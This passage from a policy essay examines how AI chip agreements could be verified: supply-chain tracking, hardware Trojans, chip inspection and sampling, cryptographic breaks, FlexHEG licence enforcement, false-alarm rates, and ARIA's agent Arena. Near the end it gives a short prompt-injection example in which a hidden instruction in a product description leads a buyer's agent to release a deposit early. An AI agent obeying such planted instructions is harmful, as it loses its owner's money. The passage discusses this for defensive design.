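All of this accounting relies on a handful of companies making the important parts. Ansari argues that this concentration will not make hardware controls possible for much longer, and that the controls may arrive too late. Ansari cites estimates that circuits that count a chip's computations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, or five and a half to eight years in total. Koopmanschap and Barten, by contrast, think that the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years and that nobody can currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips.

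These positions are closer than they look, because "the coming years" could easily be fewer than eight. Whether the controls need everyone's consent matters more. The United States and its allies could now order tracking for most of the world's leading accelerators without China's consent. That power will shrink as China makes more of its own, and Transformer reported in 2025 that China planned to triple its output of AI chips the following year. Ansari's warning is convincing for controls that one side imposes on the other.

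It is weaker for a treaty that both sides have signed. If China lets them in, inspectors can count chips at a Chinese factory as well as at a Taiwanese one. Ten large factories are not much harder to watch than five. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that even a secret chip factory would be bigger and easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

For a treaty, chips that have already been sold set the more pressing time limit. Each year without a register adds more chips whose history a verifier would have to reconstruct, while improvements in training reduce the number of chips needed for a violation. Some of the tracking hardware may take eight years, but a list of serial numbers, buyers and destinations needs no new technology. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep such a list for exported chips. Rehman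 thinks it should be compulsory, partly because a future treaty could use the records. That seems right, because a sale to a shell company can't be recorded after the company has disappeared, whereas a missed location check can be repeated later.

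## Trusting the chip's maker and its cryptography for years

A verifier that had located every accelerator in a rival state would still have to decide whether to trust the chips' reports. An American inspector would hesitate to rely on a chip that Huawei designed, and a Chinese inspector on one that NVIDIA designed, because either government could secretly pressure its own companies. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying limits on AI training, relies on chips that log their own activity. It warns that a state could tamper with the supply chain and later disable or falsify those logs undetected. The party being inspected, for its part, worries that a chip from the verifier will leak its secrets.

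Factory tests show whether a chip does what its designers intended. A rival also wants to know whether it does anything else, which is much harder to test. Engineers call a hidden malicious alteration a *hardware Trojan*. Like the hidden switch in a warhead instrument, it can stay inactive until it receives a particular input. If the trigger is a single 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need almost 300 years on average to find it.

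### From the design to the signing key

A chip begins as code that describes its logic. The designers license many standard blocks from other firms and use closed commercial software to turn the code into a layout. HiPEAC, a European network of computing researchers, sees outside firms and closed design tools as ways for malicious changes to get into a design. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* reports that chip companies learn little about the security of the blocks they license. A change at this stage ends up in every copy of the chip. Reviewers who have the code can look for it, but a function hidden on purpose may look like an accidental error.

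Most chip companies have no factory, so they send the layout to a manufacturer such as TSMC. The factory makes *masks*, the stencils that print each layer of the chip, and could alter the circuit while making them. It could also keep the circuit's shape but alter the *dopants*, traces of other elements that determine how each transistor behaves. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues worked out how to weaken one of Intel's random-number generators this way. An attacker would have to try only about four billion values, which an ordinary computer can do quickly, and the generator would still pass its self-test. An ordinary microscope would show nothing unusual, though other researchers later found that an electron microscope can reveal such changes. One researcher told Semiconductor Engineering that a domestic factory doesn't remove the danger, because foreign spies could work there too.

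During packaging, when workers join the finished silicon to its memory and connections, someone could swap the silicon or add an extra piece. X-rays can show an extra piece, but a replacement of the same size may look identical. Someone could also swap the silicon in just a few chosen units, and inspectors who examine other units will not find it.

The maker also has to give each chip the secret key that signs its reports. If someone copies the key at this point, the chip will show no sign of it. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) suggests that each chip derive its key from its own manufacturing variations, using a physically unclonable function, so that nobody has to install or know the key. A dishonest factory could still add a circuit that reveals the key, so the proposal also requires proof that the factory followed the design.

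*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the defences against such attacks and concluded that no single technique gives enough protection. Cankaya and colleagues apply this conclusion to a highly capable adversary to explain why they designed their gateway to need no jointly trusted processor. They add that nobody can patch these alterations once the chips are in use. Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several defences and applying the strictest to the chips where a successful attack would do most harm. They also recommend that neutral organisations do the checking, since manufacturers guard their data closely.

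### Open designs, microscopes and proofs

With an open design, such as that of the small security processor OpenTitan, both sides can read the chip's code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that open processors are far slower than leading AI hardware, and that building a data centre both sides trust might take years of collaboration. Using an open design only for a small processor that does the checking is more practical. Baker and colleagues also argue for separate verification hardware, because if the AI chip also does the checking, fixing a security flaw may mean delaying or replacing the whole chip, of which there could be millions.

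Even if a chip's design is published, the factory may not have followed it. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a camera can photograph a chip's circuits through its back without damaging it. Bellemare cites a method like this from the hardware engineer Andrew Huang. The images are too coarse to show individual transistors in a modern chip, but they can show whether the large blocks match the design. Inspectors could check every unit this way if the packaging leaves the back exposed, which makes the method useful for detecting swapped chips.

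To see finer detail, a laboratory has to destroy the chip, stripping it layer by layer and photographing each one with an electron microscope. Endres Puschner and colleagues tested this method in 2023 on four chips from different generations. One team changed the chips' plans in 40 places so that they no longer matched the chips, and another team found 37 of the changes. The three it missed were all on the newest chip, which used 28-nanometre technology that was already more than a decade old. The second team also raised about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million circuit elements.

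A leading accelerator is much harder to examine because it has about 800 square millimetres of silicon. At a resolution of 5 nanometres and ten million pixels a second, one microscope would take 37 days to photograph a single layer, and the chip has more than a dozen layers.

Buyers of ready-made processors often have no design to check the chip against. *COVERT* (2026) describes a way to test such processors for hardware Trojans by causing events that rarely happen inside them, since a Trojan's designer would probably choose a rare event as the trigger. This makes a tester more likely to set off a Trojan, but a clean result does not prove that the chip has none.

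Older chips are easier to inspect. The 6502, a processor from 1975, has about 3,500 transistors, all large enough to see with an optical microscope, while NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion. A company that made a chip in the 1980s also could not have known that a treaty would use it decades later. Chips this old are fast enough to count neutrons but too slow to hash a data centre's traffic.

The two sides could also manufacture a chip together. They could conceivably watch every step in a factory that makes simple chips, but a leading factory puts each wafer through hundreds of steps over several months, and its owner would have to show a rival its most valuable trade secrets. Alternatively, one country could make the transistors and another could add the wiring, so that the first factory never sees the whole circuit. This would make it harder for the first factory to design a targeted change,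 but the two factories' processes would have to match closely.

Engineers can prove mathematically that a chip's design has a particular property, such as never sending the secret key to an output pin. Unlike a test, the proof covers every possible sequence of inputs. But it covers only the properties that someone thought to specify, and the factory can still build a chip that differs from the design.

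AI tools may reduce the work of checking designs. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used one to examine the block that receives configuration commands in an open NVIDIA accelerator design. The tool identified a possible flaw, that the block did not check who had sent a command, and generated tests for it. In simulation, the block passed on 30 of 31 commands to other parts of the chip without checking the sender. The remaining command went to an unused address. Hasan and colleagues caution that other parts of a complete chip might block such commands, and that engineers must confirm the AI's suggestions by simulation or proof. The missing check was also visible in the code, so the experiment doesn't show that the tool would find something a state had hidden.

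### How many copies to destroy

Choosing at random which copies to use and which to take apart, as with warhead instruments, reduces the parties' dependence on any one of these methods. Suppose the parties order 1,000 identical processors, and the manufacturer has altered 100 of them. If inspectors destroy 29 at random and always recognise an alteration, the chance that all 29 are clean is about 0.9²⁹, or 5%. They therefore have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered copy. The number rises steeply if the manufacturer has altered fewer:

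| Altered copies among 1,000 | Copies to destroy for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 29 |
| 10 | 258 |
| 1 | 950 |

If the laboratory recognises only half of the altered copies it examines, the first figure rises to nearly 60.

Destroying 950 processors to find a single altered one is absurd, but choosing at random which copies to use already gives good protection against it. If the parties draw the 20 processors they need at random from the 1,000, the chance of drawing the altered one is 2%, and the manufacturer cannot direct it to the site where it would be most useful. With ten altered copies, the chance that at least one goes into use rises to about 18%, so destroying some of the others becomes worthwhile. The parties should draw the copies only after the whole order has arrived, and should seal the chosen ones immediately so that nobody can swap them.

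The method is weakest against a change to the design or the masks, because every copy then has the same flaw. Dismantling more chips doesn't help, since a laboratory that can't recognise the flaw in one won't recognise it in the others. The method is also expensive for accelerators. Destroying 300 of them at $30,000 each would cost $9 million before any laboratory work.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

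A sensor or gateway may serve for ten years, and in that time somebody may find a weakness in the mathematics behind its signatures. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that each company had found flaws in cryptography the internet relies on while testing its unreleased AI models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start. The companies did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the public faced no immediate threat.

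They also said that the weaknesses do not affect the US *post-quantum* standards, which are newer algorithms based on different mathematics and meant to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027.

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive government systems that day to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in The Register that British officials also confirmed the discovery and saw no immediate threat. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

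Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms are weak. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded from the agency's detailed guidance that signatures and encryption using 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than expected. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, found support for this in Google's plans for its Chrome browser. Chrome will stop accepting one such curve, P-256, in certificates used to authenticate other certificates, but will still accept 2,048-bit RSA keys there. The inference is plausible, but neither the companies nor the governments have confirmed it. If it is right, it matters for attestation because Intel's processors sign their reports using P-256, while AMD and NVIDIA use a longer curve.

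### What a break would undo

The damage to a verification system depends on which assumption fails:

| What becomes possible | What a cheat could do | What the verifier could still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Working out a secret key from the public key | Sign false readings, attestation reports, certificates and software updates | Seals, inspections, and hashes it already holds |
| Finding two inputs with the same hash | Commit to one record or program and later show another | Commitments from before anyone could do this |
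| Forging a mathematical proof | Get a false claim accepted | Re-execution, where the prover can share the data |

Breaking a signature scheme is worse than stealing a key from one device. A party that breaks the scheme can forge signatures using only the public key, without touching the device, so the tamper-evident enclosure records nothing. If that party derives the maker's root key, it can create false certificates for any number of chips. Simmons's seismic station had three signing modules so that no state had to trust the others, but if all three used the same scheme, a single break would defeat them all. The parties should therefore choose schemes based on different mathematics.

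Hash functions usually fail in stages. In 2004 researchers found pairs of inputs with the same hash under MD5, which was then widely used. By 2012 the makers of the Flame spyware had used this weakness to forge a certificate that Microsoft's software accepted. However, nobody has found a practical way to find a different input that matches an existing MD5 hash. An MD5 commitment made before 2004 would therefore probably still bind its maker, but a new one would not.

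Many of the shortest zero-knowledge proofs depend on *pairings*, a technique based on elliptic curves. In guidance that Garrett quotes, the NSA tells operators to look for pairing-based cryptography in their systems. The agency flags algorithms simply for not being on its approved list, so the guidance doesn't show that pairings are weak. Other proof systems rely only on hash functions, but their proofs are larger.

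### Records signed before the break

Suppose a tribunal in 2030 examines a seismic recording signed in 2025, and somebody broke the signature scheme in 2028. As with a stolen key, the signature is good evidence only if an outside timestamp shows that it existed before the break.

The timestamping service's own signature may use the broken scheme too. Surety, an American company, found a simple way around that in the 1990s. It combined its customers' hashes into one value and printed it every week in the *New York Times*. Nobody can go back and change thousands of old newspapers. For an agreement, the parties could protect their archive in a similar way:

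1. They build a Merkle tree of all existing records, including the signatures, using a strong hash function.
2. They sign the root with a newer scheme while the old one is still secure.
3. Each party keeps a copy of the root, and they publish it where neither can alter it.
4. They repeat the process whenever a hash function or signature scheme starts to look weak.

The parties may not know when the old scheme stopped being secure. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. A state accused on the basis of American records from 2025 could claim that an American agency had forged them. That claim would be hard to disprove from the signatures alone, but much less convincing if the accused state had itself handed over a hash of the same records at the time.

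New algorithms cannot protect encrypted data that an adversary has already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting such data now to decrypt later. A rival that recorded a data centre's encrypted traffic in 2025 might be able to read it by 2030, even if the data centre had since changed algorithms.

### Replacing an algorithm inside a device

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) is NIST's plan for leaving the older public-key algorithms, published in October 2026. It discourages RSA and elliptic curves of every approved size after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026) and disallows them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). Soghoian reports that in December NIST said it would soon set earlier dates. A device installed in 2027 with a ten-year life would still be in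 use after even the original 2035 deadline.

Software can usually switch cryptographic algorithms, but hardware often can't. Garrett notes that among the security chips that hold computers' identity keys, most that are more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256. He estimates that physically extracting a key from one costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a weak key inside the chip may still be safer than a strong key on a disk. That comparison is sensible for a company, but a treaty verifier should worry more about the mathematical attack even if both cost the same, because it leaves no damage for an inspector to find.

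A chip's cryptography may have to remain secure for as long as the chip is in use. In one proposal for controlling AI accelerators, described by Ansari, each chip would contain up to 10,000 tiny circuits that stop it from working without a valid licence. Each circuit would check the licence's elliptic-curve signature against a public key built permanently into the silicon. If somebody broke that curve, a violator could issue its own licences, and the only remedy would be to replace the chips.

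The post-quantum signature standard, ML-DSA, avoids the known weaknesses, but its signatures take 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256. The extra size makes little difference to a data centre, but a sensor that signs a reading every ten seconds would send at least 21 megabytes of signatures a day instead of about half a megabyte. During the transition, a device could sign everything with both an old scheme and a new one, so a forger would have to break both.

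A device with replaceable algorithms is safer against new discoveries but gives a cheat another way in. Updates are necessary anyway, since Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware. But whoever can change the signing software can also make it sign false readings. An agreement could handle an update as follows:

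1. Both parties examine the new software and sign it.
2. The device installs it only if both signatures are valid.
3. The device generates a new key, and its old key signs the new public key. If the old scheme is already broken, an inspector has to collect the new public key in person.
4. After an agreed date, the verifier rejects signatures from the old scheme, so a cheat cannot go back to it.

The code that checks those two signatures is the hardest part to replace, because a cheat who could change it could approve any update. It should therefore use a signature scheme whose security depends only on a hash function. These signatures can be several kilobytes long, but the device checks them only when an update arrives.

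## From evidence to consequences, including rules built into devices

A device that installs only software both parties have signed could enforce an agreement as well as report on it, by shutting down when its owner breaks the rules. Nobody would then have to review the evidence and decide what to do. Parties who find that too drastic can leave the decision to people, or set money aside in advance to be transferred automatically under a fixed rule.

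### People, deposits and devices

Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz became public in August 2002. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and the UN Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. Iran spent part of those four years in negotiations, during which it temporarily suspended enrichment. When people judge evidence, they can hear an explanation, compare several sources and choose a penalty that fits. They can also correct themselves later, for example by overturning a fine or lifting sanctions. But they may do nothing, and a violator that stalls long enough may keep what it gained.

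*Escrow* makes stalling less useful. The parties hand money to a third party before the agreement starts, with instructions on when to release it. Surat's factories paid deposits of this kind, though a regulator still made the deductions. A *smart contract* can make them without a regulator. It is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep in common, and it can hold money and pay it out under set conditions. For a factory, it might work like this:

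1. The factory and the regulator agree on the code, and the factory pays in a deposit.
2. The chimney monitor signs each day's total and sends it to the contract.
3. The contract checks the signature and compares the total with the limit.
4. If the total is too high, the contract pays part of the deposit to the regulator.

This takes minutes. But the program has no access to anything outside the ledger, so it treats a false total with a valid signature the same as a true one.

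ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes a project in which AI agents that did not trust each other negotiated contracts and wrote them as smart contracts. Samuele Marro, who led the project, says the resulting enforcement systems "cannot be undermined". That is too strong. In June 2016 an attacker used a bug in the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, to withdraw about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The program had run exactly as written, and people had to undo the mistake without an agreed procedure. Five weeks later most of Ethereum's users switched to a version of the ledger that returned the money, while a minority kept the old one.

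A contract could be written from the start to hold each payment for 14 days, during which a panel can cancel it. If the panel does nothing, the payment goes through.

The penalty cannot exceed the deposit, so a party with billions to gain would have to deposit billions. Someone also has to hold the money, which is awkward for states. In September 2023 the United States let about $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue move from South Korea to accounts in Qatar, to be spent on food and medicine. A month later, after Hamas attacked Israel, American and Qatari officials reportedly agreed to stop Iran from drawing on it.

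| Route | Who decides | How fast | How to undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge the evidence | An inspectorate, court or treaty body | Weeks to years | Appeal, repayment, lifting sanctions |
| Escrow moves money | Whoever agreed the release rule | Minutes, plus any waiting period | Cancellation while the payment waits, repayment afterwards |
| The device refuses to act | Whoever signed its rules | Under a second for a blocked task, up to months for an expiring licence | A new licence or rule, unless the device has destroyed itself |

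### A second processor beside the accelerator

FlexHEG, the 2025 proposal to enclose AI accelerators, is a detailed design for the third route. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* places a "guarantee processor" in the enclosure, between the accelerator and the outside world. All instructions and data pass through this processor, so it can record which calculations the accelerator receives, what data goes in and out, and which other chips the accelerator exchanges data with. It might also read the accelerator's memory and compare the declared work with the power consumed.

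The accelerator could still misreport its work, so the guarantee processor would recalculate a random part of each result. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to keep up with one of the 192 computing units in an NVIDIA Blackwell chip. For existing machines, they favour building it into the network card, which some buyers already replace with their own. But accelerators in the same rack often exchange data over faster links that bypass the card, so a guarantee processor there would need another way to monitor that traffic.

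Many proposed rules limit the total computation that goes into a model, which no single chip can measure. Petrie and Aarne would count it across a cluster as follows:

1. The operator switches every accelerator off and on again to clear its memory. Each guarantee processor starts a new session with a count of zero.
2. Each one counts the operations its own accelerator performs.
3. When an accelerator sends data to another, its guarantee processor attaches a log of every session that could have influenced the data, with the count for each.
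4. The receiving processor adds any new sessions to its own log. For sessions already there, it keeps the higher count.
5. The total for any piece of data is the sum of the counts in its log.

Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again, giving 5,000. The log instead lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B separately, so A gets the correct total of 3,000. For a million accelerators, the log takes up only about 30 megabytes.

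The method counts everything that could have influenced the result, so it can overstate the total. If an operator runs weather simulations for a week and then starts training without switching the machines off, the simulations count towards the limit. An honest operator who forgets to switch them off could have a permitted training run blocked.

A dishonest operator could take a half-trained model out of the cluster and bring it back as ordinary data, resetting its operation count to zero. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose hashing incoming data and requiring an auditor to confirm either where it came from or that the hash is at least, say, three months old. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, reaching 10²⁷ this way would take ten stages with nine waits between them, or 27 months of waiting. An operator could also train several specialised models, each below the limit, and combine them later.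 *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests setting limits low enough to allow for this.

The guarantee processor can block a task by holding back data or withholding the keys that other accelerators need to decrypt it. The design stops an accelerator altogether through a signed licence that expires unless renewed. The owner, who controls the cables, could block a "stop" command but cannot forge a renewal. Licences can arrive over a one-way link, so even a data centre with no internet connection can use them. With three-month licences, though, an accelerator could keep working for up to three months after the authorities decided to stop it.

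### Who signs the rules

The guarantee processor leaves the factory with the public keys of n approvers and accepts new rules only with valid signatures from k of them. It ignores signatures from anyone else and counts each approver once.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest starting with a few major states or blocs that must all approve new rules. Smaller states could act together as one approver. Each set of rules would expire after about three months, so that owners have to install the next one. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old ones, so that no single state could demand concessions by threatening to let every accelerator stop.

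Extensions create a loophole if they need only one state's signature. Suppose three states agree on stricter rules, and one of them secretly extends the old rules for accelerators in a hidden data centre. Those accelerators cannot detect that stricter rules exist. Requiring two signatures prevents this, but it also lets two states together make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting each state's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting documents. They leave the details to further research.

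Majority voting on new rules is faster, but a major state would worry about being outvoted. If a rule needs seven of ten votes to pass, a state needs four votes to block it alone, so a state with three could face a rule that slows the type of chip it relies on. Major states would therefore probably insist on a veto, and the group could then adopt only rules that its most risk-tolerant member accepts.

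### Reporting a breach or preventing it

In what Aarne and Petrie call a verification-based agreement, the devices only report. A state that breaks the rules or stops reporting risks retaliation, and other states may stop complying too. In a ruleset-based agreement, the devices block forbidden work.

Rules built into devices prevent a state from leaving an agreement overnight, because it would first have to make or obtain unrestricted chips, which gives the other states time to react. The rules also bind groups that do not fear punishment, and they still apply to smuggled chips. However, a rule can cover only what the device can check. For example, a device running a search for security flaws in software cannot detect whether the owner plans to repair them or exploit them.

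A larger danger is that the rules fail for one side only. If a state discovers a bug that frees all its own accelerators, it can refuse to sign the repair while its rivals' accelerators stay restricted. Under a verification-based agreement, the rivals can respond as soon as they detect the breach, because their accelerators are not restricted. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that verification would probably be more stable, although a collapse could start a very fast race.

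They support this with a simple model of two rival powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, and winning a race for AI dominance is worth W. Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe, which happens in a race with probability r. If the side that defects first wins with probability p, provided there is no catastrophe, defecting is worth W(1 − r)p on average. The agreement is stable if

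W(1 − r)p < 1.

With W = 1.5 and r = 10%, it holds as long as p is below 74%. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection could keep p below that. They base their figure for r partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

Aarne and Petrie make an algebraic slip when they state that the agreement is stable for any value of p if r is greater than 1/W. Their own inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/W. With W = 5 and r = 25%, the agreement would be stable under their rule, but a defector with an even chance of winning would get 1.9 instead of 1. The slip does not affect the 74% figure.

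But that figure is sensitive to the assumptions. If winning is worth 2, the limit on p falls to 56%. Aarne and Petrie recognise that states would probably prefer defeat by a rival to a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.5 and the other values stay the same, the limit falls from 74% to 61%. A state that already leads may not join. With an 80% chance of winning, it would get 1.08 from racing, so the other side would have to offer it a better deal.

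The inequality also assumes that each side is sure the other will comply. Suppose p is 70%, just inside the original limit. A state that defects while the other complies gets 0.945, slightly less than the 1 it would get by complying. But if the other side defects first, a state that complies gets only 0.405. If both defect at once and have equal chances of winning, each gets 0.675. Complying is then better only if the other side's chance of defecting is below 17%. If faster detection cuts p to 55%, complying remains better until that chance reaches 79%. Fast detection therefore helps even between states that would comply if they trusted each other, because a state that wrongly trusts its partner loses less.

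### Thirty-seven false alarms

Suppose a verifier checks 100,000 devices every day, and each check of an honest device has a one-in-a-million chance of raising a false alarm. That makes 36.5 million checks a year and about 37 false alarms. If there is also one real breach a year and the check always catches it, fewer than 3% of alarms are real.

An automatic fine of $1 million per alarm would cost honest owners about $37 million a year and the violator $1 million. An honest firm with 1,000 devices would pay an average of $365,000 a year, which would give it a good reason not to join the agreement.

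For 95% of alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 700 million. Nobody could show by testing that a check was that reliable, because it would take about two billion checks of honest devices without a false alarm, or 57 years of daily checks on all 100,000 devices.

Repeating the check helps if errors are random, because the chance of two independent false alarms in a row is one in a trillion. But some errors have lasting causes, such as an unusual program that always triggers a false alarm. If a tenth of false alarms have such causes, about four a year will survive a second check. The second check should also use stored records, since a cheat could stop cheating after the first alarm.

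Several alarms arriving together are better evidence than a single alarm. If false alarms average one every ten days, three would occur on the same day by chance about once in 18 years. A forbidden project on 1,000 accelerators would set off about 500 alarms in a day, even if each check caught only half of them. But a software fault could also set off many alarms at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. If devices were built to destroy themselves after a certain number of alarms, they could not be repaired after such a fault.

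Automatic responses should therefore be easy to reverse. A device could save its records, pause the task and request an inspection, while people decide on any penalty. One pause every ten days across 100,000 accelerators would hardly be noticeable, because a large training run can already stop several times a day.

Owners also need a way to clear themselves without revealing secrets. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an owner could write a harmless program that triggers the same alarm. That would show that the check can raise false alarms, but an inspector would still need evidence about what the owner was actually running.

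### The off-switch as a weapon

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, an accelerator designed for the Chinese market under American export rules. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking in exported chips, and said American experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence of a backdoor, and NVIDIA denied that its chips had any. The following week NVIDIA's chief security officer wrote that building in kill switches would be a gift to hackers.

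The accusation was unproven, but the fear behind it is reasonable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* itself calls a general licence requirement "effectively a remote off-switch". Other industries already have such switches. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and found that someone had locked it remotely. Few people objected, but the same feature could disrupt a country's harvest. In 2023 Polish security researchers reported that trains made by Newag contained code that stopped them from running after a stay at a competitor's workshop. Newag denied putting it there.

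FlexHEG's designers reply that they would publish the design and let all parties inspect the factories. The circuit that responds to tampering would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. A verification-based agreement would not need an off-switch. Aarne and Petrie suggest that, if there were licences, a signature from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a device running, so it would stop only if all of them refused.

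That last safeguard makes another kind of abuse easier, because one friendly state could keep a violator's devices running. Suppose that in a given year each of three states has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a licence and a 5% chance of wrongly granting one, independently of the others.

| Signatures needed | Chance that an honest owner loses its licence | Chance that a violator keeps its licence |
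|---|---|---|
| All three | 14% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Any one | 0.01% | 14% |

Requiring two of three signatures, the obvious compromise, effectively gives control of the switch to any two signers who are close allies, because allied states do not decide independently. China would hardly accept a system in which the United States and an ally held two of the three keys.

Surveillance is a separate concern. In one version of flexHEG, accelerators ask a central authority for permission before they exchange data, which would give that authority a record of every cluster. Another version uses a local list of approved devices and creates no such record. Aarne and Petrie also argue that owners would know what they were reporting and could refuse. The ability to refuse is weak protection where the government can make refusal a crime. They recommend keeping enforcement out of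 personal devices, which would limit the harm.

Permanent rules could also lock in the judgement of whichever governments wrote them. The proposal includes a minimum set of rights that no later update could remove, such as the right to run any program on a small cluster. But nobody could force owners to repair a mistake in those rights. Rules that expire can be corrected, but owners then depend on the next signature being issued.

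Aarne and Petrie argue that governments are unlikely to build such a system unless they think AI is as dangerous as nuclear technology, in which case they would impose some oversight anyway. Even if that is true, a later government could still use the switch in a trade dispute. Rival states could more easily start with devices that only report, then add blocking for narrow purposes once they had seen how often the reports were wrong.

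### Agreements between AI agents

ARIA hopes that AI agents will make very large numbers of small agreements for their owners. In its thesis for the Scaling Trust programme, it imagines a delivery vehicle's agent paying residents' agents for the pollution the vehicle brings into their street. No one would negotiate over a £0.02 payment today. Automatic payment makes sense for such a small sum because a wrong charge does little harm. But someone still has to measure the pollution, and a £200 sensor would need 10,000 such payments to cover its cost.

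Another of ARIA's examples is a lender that proves it has deleted a borrower's financial history. Deletion is much harder to prove, because no cryptographic proof can show that nobody kept a copy. The lender could show that the data stayed inside a protected machine that later erased them, but that depends on attestation and shares its weaknesses.

ARIA divides the agent's work into four parts: finding out what its owner wants to protect, negotiating terms with other agents, choosing or designing a security protocol to carry out those terms, and reporting back with evidence. The programme has nearly £50 million and funds open-source tools for these tasks and research into stronger guarantees. *ARIA Scaling Trust*, a notice for applicants, offered £200,000 to £2 million for each tools project and £2 million to £3 million for each research centre. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026)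 set out plans for three research centres, four to six tools teams and four to twelve smaller research teams.

The third part of the programme is the Arena, a physical space in the UK where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy. They will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products and services. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Scaling Trust Arena* advertised a contract of up to £10 million over three years to build it. ARIA planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026, but now expects to open it in early 2027. ARIA is working with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design. The best teams will share a prize pool of several million pounds.

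Some teams will earn rewards for finding weaknesses in the others' systems. This is the right approach, since the easiest attack may be on the agent's judgement. Suppose a seller's product description contains a hidden instruction that persuades the buyer's agent to release a deposit early. The signature would be valid and the smart contract would pay out correctly, but the buyer would still lose the money. Owners can limit such losses by capping what an agent may spend without asking them. The Arena could measure how often these tricks work, although a team that finds a flaw worth more than the prize has a reason to keep it secret.
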